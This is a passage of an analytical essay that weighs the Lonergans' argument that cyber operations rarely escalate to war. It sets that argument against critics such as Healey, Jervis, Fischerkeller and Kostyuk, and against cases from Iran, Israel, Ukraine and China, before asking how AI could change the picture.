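Erica Lonergan uses the word "substitute" herself in her Irregular Warfare Initiative article, where she attributes the difference from 2019 to the higher stakes. In 2019 Iran had destroyed an unmanned aircraft, but this time Americans had died. In her view, the bombing targeted Iran's interests abroad and the groups it supported, while the less costly cyber attack was apparently aimed at Iran itself.

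She also notes that officials had told NBC beforehand that the response would include cyber operations. She thinks this was probably the first time the United States was known to have warned of its own cyber attack. The warning was too vague to help Iran defend itself, but it made Iran more likely to recognise the attack as American.

Two crises can't establish how often states use cyber operations in either way. In *Fighting in Cyberspace* (2024), Nadiya Kostyuk and Erik Gartzke looked for a general pattern by statistically analyzing countries' cyber and conventional disputes over time. The data cover rivals between 2000 and 2010, according to a summary of the research in *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022). Kostyuk and Gartzke found that states generally used cyber and military operations independently, rather than as substitutes or complements.

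Their explanation is partly practical, since gaining access to computer systems is slow and hard to time with events on the ground. Cyber and military operations also serve different purposes. Hacking is useful for stealing information or influencing opinion, but seizing a neighbour's territory still requires troops.

Kostyuk and Gartzke did find a connection, which they call indirect substitution. A country takes part in more cyber conflict as its internet access grows. The economic changes that come with the internet also make conquest less worthwhile, because wealth depends more on knowledge and finance and less on territory. Cyber conflict therefore rises while conventional conflict falls, without any leader choosing a cyber attack over an air strike.

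It is hard to generalise from Hormuz if rivals rarely use cyber operations in place of force. In that case, the operations can't be preventing many wars, and states may be fighting less for reasons that have little to do with hacking. Kostyuk and Gartzke accept some exceptions, such as Stuxnet, which they regard as a substitute for Israeli air strikes. Their data end before most of the American cases in the book. US Cyber Command only became operational in 2010, so the option Trump had in 2019 barely existed in the period they studied.

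Evidence from wars also suggests that cyber attacks are difficult to coordinate with fighting. In *Invisible Digital Front* (2017), Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared the timing of the two in Ukraine and Syria. In Syria the timing of the cyber attacks was independent of the fighting, and in Ukraine hackers on both sides had trouble even responding to battlefield events.

### Would a rival see restraint or weakness?

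Fiona Cunningham, co-author of *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, responded to the idea of accommodative signals with *Accommodative Signaling in Cyberspace and the Role of Risk*, published in *Security Studies* in August 2022. The Lonergans answered that December with *Cyber Operations and Signaling*.

The Lonergans' argument can be challenged on risk. They mostly compare the damage that cyber attacks and bombs do, but even a cyber attack meant to calm a crisis can alarm a rival that sees it as the first step of something larger.

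Michael Fischerkeller makes a related objection in *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?* (2022), an Atlantic Council essay that predates the book. He is responding to Jensen and Valeriano's claim, in their 2019 Atlantic Council brief, that cyber operations had tended to offer great powers "offramps" from escalation. He points out that no two nuclear-armed peers have ever used cyber operations against each other in a militarised crisis, so nobody knows from experience what would happen.

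He also argues that evidence from ordinary rivalry is a poor guide to crises, when leaders feel short of time and think war is likely. In a standard dataset of militarised disputes, only 23 percent included a crisis. Fischerkeller found no crises in the cyber disputes that Valeriano, Jensen and Ryan Maness had collected. This is a strong objection to using the Lonergans' chapter on rivalries as evidence about crises. It has less force against their chapter on crises, which they wrote to deal with the difference between crises and ordinary rivalry.

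Fischerkeller worries most about attacks that the attacker can reverse, which some American officials and scholars consider safer. He borrows from Thomas Schelling, the theorist of nuclear bargaining, who thought the advantage in a crisis goes to the side that leaves its opponent the last chance to avoid disaster. A state that uses a reversible attack keeps that chance for itself, so its rival may conclude that the state is looking for a way out and push harder. Fischerkeller thinks this is especially likely in a crisis over Taiwan, because Chinese leaders already believe the United States is in decline.

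The Lonergans and Fischerkeller therefore agree that a cyber attack signals limited resolve, but they disagree about how a rival will respond. Iran's leaders may have welcomed a chance to step back in June 2019 because they didn't want a war with a much stronger country. A rival that thought it could win might see the same restraint as an opportunity.

Surveys of the attacking side can't settle this. In Jensen and Valeriano's experiment, participants said whether they wanted to escalate before they saw their options, and the researchers had already decided which options counted as de-escalatory. Participants who wanted to calm the crisis tended to choose the cyber options. As Fischerkeller points out, this shows how the people using a cyber operation see it, not how the other side would. Jensen and Valeriano conceded that this question was still open.

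The book's crises have the same gap in evidence. Showing that a cyber operation calmed a crisis would require evidence that the attacker would otherwise have used force and that the rival held back because of what it saw. Some evidence suggests that Iran found the 2019 attack easy to ignore, but Trump had his own reasons for deciding against killing people. The case for a calming effect is weaker still in 2024. Kataib Hezbollah, the militia that American officials most suspected of the attack in Jordan, announced on 30 January that it was suspending operations against American forces, three days before the American strikes and cyber operations began.

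## What do critics and later events say about the argument?

H-Diplo and the Robert Jervis International Security Studies Forum published a roundtable on the book on 6 December 2024. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reviewed it for *Perspectives on Politics* in February 2025. Critics had already raised several important objections in response to the 2019 article, before the book appeared. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis answered the article in 2020, and Healey returned to the question in 2025 with Virpratap Vikram Singh, a researcher at the International Institute for Strategic Studies.

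### What the public record leaves out

Public data omit most secret operations, and Healey and Jervis show in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* how this might distort the evidence. In 2018 President Trump reportedly gave the CIA more freedom to launch cyberattacks on Iranian infrastructure and to steal and leak material from Iran and Russia. If either country then retaliated, researchers would have recorded the retaliation as an unprovoked attack, and most members of Congress would have seen it that way too.

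Motives can be just as hard to see. According to US intelligence, Vladimir Putin was convinced that the Panama Papers, a leak of embarrassing financial records, were an American covert action. This was part of his reason for interfering in the 2016 election, and American hackers later attacked the Russian troll farm. Putin would have counted the leak as the first of three moves, but a dataset of cyber incidents would probably start with the election interference.

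The objection only slightly weakens the claim that cyber attacks haven't started wars, since a war is very hard to hide. It is a bigger problem for the claim that governments respond mildly, because outsiders can't distinguish a government that issues a few indictments and also retaliates in secret from one that only issues indictments. The missing evidence may also include incidents that nearly escalated, which would be more informative than many more cases of ordinary spying.

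### Was it the technology or the times?

Healey and Jervis accept that cyber attacks have so far tended to relieve pressure in disputes between states, but they doubt that this will last if the next few decades are more dangerous than the last few. Their term "situational cyber stability" means that a capability that calms a dispute when both sides want to limit it may worsen it when they expect a war.

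Healey and Jervis describe several ways the situation could change. States might start a crisis by attacking networks that a rival's economy can't do without. Crises over other matters might become more common, and governments would take more risks in cyberspace during them. In the worst crises, each side might want to attack first, before the other found and fixed the flaws its attack relied on. They call this last change the "escalation inversion" and compare it to the mobilisation timetables of 1914, which made waiting seem dangerous.

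This directly challenges the idea of cyber operations as imperfect tools. A government that expects to be at war next week will accept drawbacks it would have refused a year earlier, such as unreliable malware or the loss of a good intelligence source. The Lonergans concede some of this in their chapter on dangerous exceptions, and they and their critics disagree mostly about how broad those exceptions are.

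Jim Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, co-wrote a report on a possible war between the United States and Russia that called the incentives to begin with a large attack in cyberspace and outer space "enormous". Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, is more sceptical. He asks what the attacker would do next, since the victim could reply with ordinary military force while still restoring its power supply. This is a good reason for leaders not to try such an attack, but Healey and Jervis's argument requires only that leaders believe it might work.

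Healey and Jervis also think conflict within cyberspace has been getting worse for decades. The US Defense Department's central cyber force had no staff in 1988, 25 people in 1998, over 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018. Attacks and organisations may have grown because there were more computers to attack and defend, but Healey and Jervis argue that states also took bigger risks with old techniques. Chinese hackers broke into both the Obama and McCain campaigns in 2008, but only to collect intelligence. In 2016 Russia stole emails by similar means and published them. This is convincing evidence that states became bolder, but it doesn't show that war became more likely, which the Lonergans' definition of escalation requires.

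In earlier work with the political scientist Jack Snyder, Healey suggested that restraint in cyberspace may simply reflect the balance of power since the Cold War. The major powers were not fighting each other over anything then, so it is unsurprising that they did not fight over hacking.

The general reluctance to go to war must account for part of the peace that the Lonergans attribute to the nature of cyber operations. When Iran shot down an American drone with a missile in June 2019, Trump decided against air strikes, and the special properties of cyber operations can't explain that restraint. But Kreps and Schneider's respondents were more restrained after cyber attacks than after comparable physical ones, so the technology probably does make some difference. The historical cases don't show how much of the peace is due to the general reluctance.

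Healey and Jervis find the same experiment worrying, because if Americans would not take even a deadly cyber attack very seriously, a rival has more reason to try one. The book's advice has a similar problem, because officials who believe cyber operations are safe may order more of them and choose riskier targets.

The United States had already begun to move in this direction in 2018, when Cyber Command adopted "persistent engagement", a strategy of continually confronting foreign hackers on other countries' networks instead of holding its capabilities in reserve as a threat. Supporters expected rivals to learn what the United States would tolerate and back off, but Healey and Jervis thought rivals might take the strategy as a challenge. The Lonergans' dataset ends in May 2020, so it covers only about two years of the new strategy.

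### Is delay good or bad?

Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, borrow from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping systems stable. Dampeners, such as limited damage and fear of retaliation, push a system back towards where it was. Amplifiers push it further away. One amplifier is the spread of military cyber commands, which need to justify their budgets and may do so by attacking rivals, who then expand their own commands.

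The most important factor is the gain, the ratio of the damage a response does to the damage done by the attack that provoked it. If each reply is half as damaging as the attack before it, an attack that does 100 units of damage leads to one that does 50, then 25, and the total never exceeds 200. If each reply is a fifth more damaging than the attack before it, the tenth attack is about five times as damaging as the first.

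Healey and Singh suggest that the gain has been high within cyberspace, where attacks have become more intense over time, but low between cyberspace and the outside world. They therefore agree with Healey and Jervis about the trend and with the Lonergans about the absence of war. But they don't try to measure the gain, and they admit that nobody can say with confidence which forces will prove stronger.

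The Lonergans think the time it takes to identify an attacker gives leaders breathing room. But Healey and Singh think long delays make escalation more likely, because a state may retaliate for something its rival did long ago and didn't consider important. The rival then sees the retaliation as an unprovoked attack and responds to it.

Both effects seem plausible. A few weeks of investigation should help after a single, publicly known attack. In a long rivalry with dozens of ongoing secret operations, the same delay makes it hard to tell which attack was a response to which. The Lonergans' cases of public attribution and sanctions mostly resemble the first situation, but the daily contest between American and Russian hackers is probably closer to the second.

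### Finding an intruder at the wrong time

In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, Buchanan and Cunningham compared Chinese and American thinking about the danger of discovering an intruder during a crisis. They wanted evidence from China because research on cyber conflict relies heavily on American experience and participants. The Lonergans' evidence from four rivalries has the same limitation.

A 2013 textbook from China's Academy of Military Science says that cyber spying and cyber attacks work on essentially the same principles, and that an operator can switch from one to the other by pressing a key. Yet it also says that reconnaissance is unlikely to start a war, without reconciling the two statements. American policy took account of the risk that a rival might mistake spying for preparation for an attack, but officials had become confident that they could control it. Buchanan and Cunningham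 therefore feared that both governments would enter a crisis expecting that their own intrusions wouldn't escalate it.

They concede that the same evidence could mean neither government worries because there is little to worry about. Some Chinese experts hold that view. Liu Yangyue of China's National University of Defense Technology argues that states don't automatically assume the worst when a rival attacks their networks. But he relies on the same data as Western scholars, so his agreement doesn't independently confirm the Lonergans' argument.

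As of 2020, China and the United States had no official military dialogue on cyber operations and no crisis hotline for them. An early attempt at talks collapsed after the Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers in 2014. The indictment was part of a restrained American response, as the Lonergans say, but it also closed one of the channels between the two governments that their book recommends.

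In February 2024, American agencies announced that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into communications, energy, transport and water networks in the United States, apparently to prepare to disrupt them in a future conflict. The hackers had kept their access to some networks for at least five years. The US government published warnings and, with a court's permission, removed the group's malware from hundreds of routers, but it didn't use force. This fits the Lonergans' argument about peacetime, but American leaders might react differently if they found the same intruders during a blockade of Taiwan.

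### Israel's strike on Hamas hackers

On 4 May 2019, an Israeli air strike hit the building used by Hamas's hackers. The next day, the Israel Defense Forces announced on Twitter that they had removed "HamasCyberHQ.exe". An Israeli general said that the hackers had been trying to harm Israeli citizens' quality of life. *Israeli attack against Hamas cyber headquarters in Gaza (2019)*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia (CCDCOE), describes the strike as retaliation for a cyber operation that Israel had already stopped by other means.

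Erica Lonergan and Jacquelyn Schneider wrote a dismissive headline for their Good Authority article, *Israel responded to a Hamas cyberattack with an airstrike*, but granted that the strike was important for debates about cyber strategy. A legal analysis in Lawfare rejected the suggestion that Israel had crossed a new line.

The circumstances of Israel's air strike on Hamas hackers support the Lonergans. Hamas had fired more than 430 rockets before the strike, according to *In a first, Israel responds to Hamas hackers with an air strike*, and Israel was already bombing other Hamas targets, including military intelligence offices. The Strategist's *HamasCyberHQ.exe has been removed* recounts that Israel's cyber commander said his side had been ahead of the hackers all along.

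But Israel blocked the attack easily, which makes its response hard to explain with the theory. The Lonergans say that victims rarely use force because cyber attacks do limited harm, yet this one apparently did none and Israel still bombed the building. Nor was it one of the book's wartime exceptions, because a failed attack on civilian life didn't threaten Israel's ability to fight. The simplest explanation is that the two sides were already at war, when attackers are targets even if their attacks fail. The case is therefore almost no guide to peacetime, but it does support Healey and Jervis's view that the situation can matter more than the technology.

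### Ukraine and after

Shortly before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network run by the American company Viasat and used by Ukraine's military. The Lonergans consider it dangerous to attack military communications just before a war, but this attack can't have caused the war because Russia had already decided to invade.

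The attack also cut off remote monitoring of thousands of wind turbines in Germany, a NATO member. The European Union, Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia in May, but none of them used force in response. NATO and Russia were not at war, so this outcome supports the Lonergans' claim about peacetime.

Seven weeks into the invasion of Ukraine, Lonergan wrote in *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* that the small role of cyber attacks in the war was no surprise, because they are hard to use against strategic targets. Hackers had apparently gained access to a company that supplied electricity to two million Ukrainians, but defenders stopped them before they did any damage. In 2023, Lonergan, Margaret Smith and Grace Mueller published another study of the war, about assumptions on the role of cyberspace in fighting.

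Whether a weapon helps to win a war is a different question from whether it escalates the war, though an army that has lost little to hackers has little reason to escalate because of them. But Ukraine is a poor test of the wartime exception, because the country was fighting for its survival from the first day and Russia was already bombing its cities. Even if a cyber attack had badly frightened either side, few non-nuclear thresholds were left to cross.

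The years before the invasion are also hard to classify as peacetime or wartime. Carnegie Endowment (2023) analysts begin the prewar period in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and fighting began in eastern Ukraine. The prewar attacks on Ukraine's power grid therefore took place between countries that were neither fully at war nor at peace. The Lonergans' distinction between peacetime and wartime fits the United States and its rivals better than it fits Russia and Ukraine in those years.

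Russia's record with its neighbours offers some evidence that doesn't depend on the United States. CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* counts the 2022 invasion as the fourth time since the Cold War that Russia used military force against a neighbour, and the seventh time it used cyber operations against one, either alone or as part of a larger campaign. So on at least three occasions, Russia used cyber operations against a neighbour without also using military force. Healey and Singh nevertheless take the invasion as a warning that some of the restraint in the historical record depended on the situation. In their view, states don't always use cyber attacks to avoid violence, and sometimes "just want to hurt".

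The war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 followed a similar order. Israel began its air strikes on 13 June. Several days later Predatory Sparrow, a hacking group with suspected links to Israel, said it had destroyed data at Iran's Bank Sepah. The group then took about $90 million in cryptocurrency from the exchange Nobitex and made it permanently inaccessible. Both countries were already attacking each other with missiles or bombs, so any separate effect of the hacking would be difficult to detect. Like the fighting in Ukraine, the case is evidence about hacking during a war and adds little to the evidence about peacetime.

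### Could AI weaken the theory?

Even setting AI aside, Healey and Singh think people on the Lonergans' side of the debate overstate how well defence works. They argue that teenagers with few resources have caused some of the most damaging incidents since the early days of the internet. Their examples include the Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider campaigns, which compromised Microsoft and disrupted major casinos. The Lonergans could answer that the skill and time they have in mind are needed to attack military targets, rather than casinos.

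AI systems can take over some of that skilled work, such as finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. In the invented dispute between Norland and Sudria, the president couldn't stop her rival's trains because her hackers needed more than two days to get into the railway network. If AI had let them get in within two days, she could have stopped the trains. If AI also helped a state regain access to a network quickly, the state would give up less intelligence by attacking, so "use it and lose it" would be a weaker reason for restraint.

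Even with AI, someone may still have to tamper with equipment or visit the site to reach a network with no internet connection. Losing a port for three days would also still not be worth a war. If states have avoided war mostly because cyberattacks do limited harm, easier attacks would mainly weaken the Lonergans' explanation for the lack of escalation within cyberspace. The danger of war would be greater if AI let a state attack many important targets at once, because the harm might then no longer be limited.

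Healey and Singh expect AI to help defenders write safer software, fix flaws automatically and notice attacks sooner, but they don't claim to know whether this will outweigh the help AI gives attackers. Jon Lindsay thinks AI is unlikely to change the patterns of cyber conflict much. Healey (2026) doubts this in *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*, his review of Lindsay's book *Age of Deception*.

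Speed may matter as much as cost. The Lonergans argue that leaders have time to think because cyberattacks are slow to prepare and slow to attribute. If AI shortened both steps, governments could more easily tell which attack was a response to which, which would reduce the confusion that worries Healey and Singh. But leaders would also have less time to decide what to do, particularly if they had allowed their systems to retaliate automatically.
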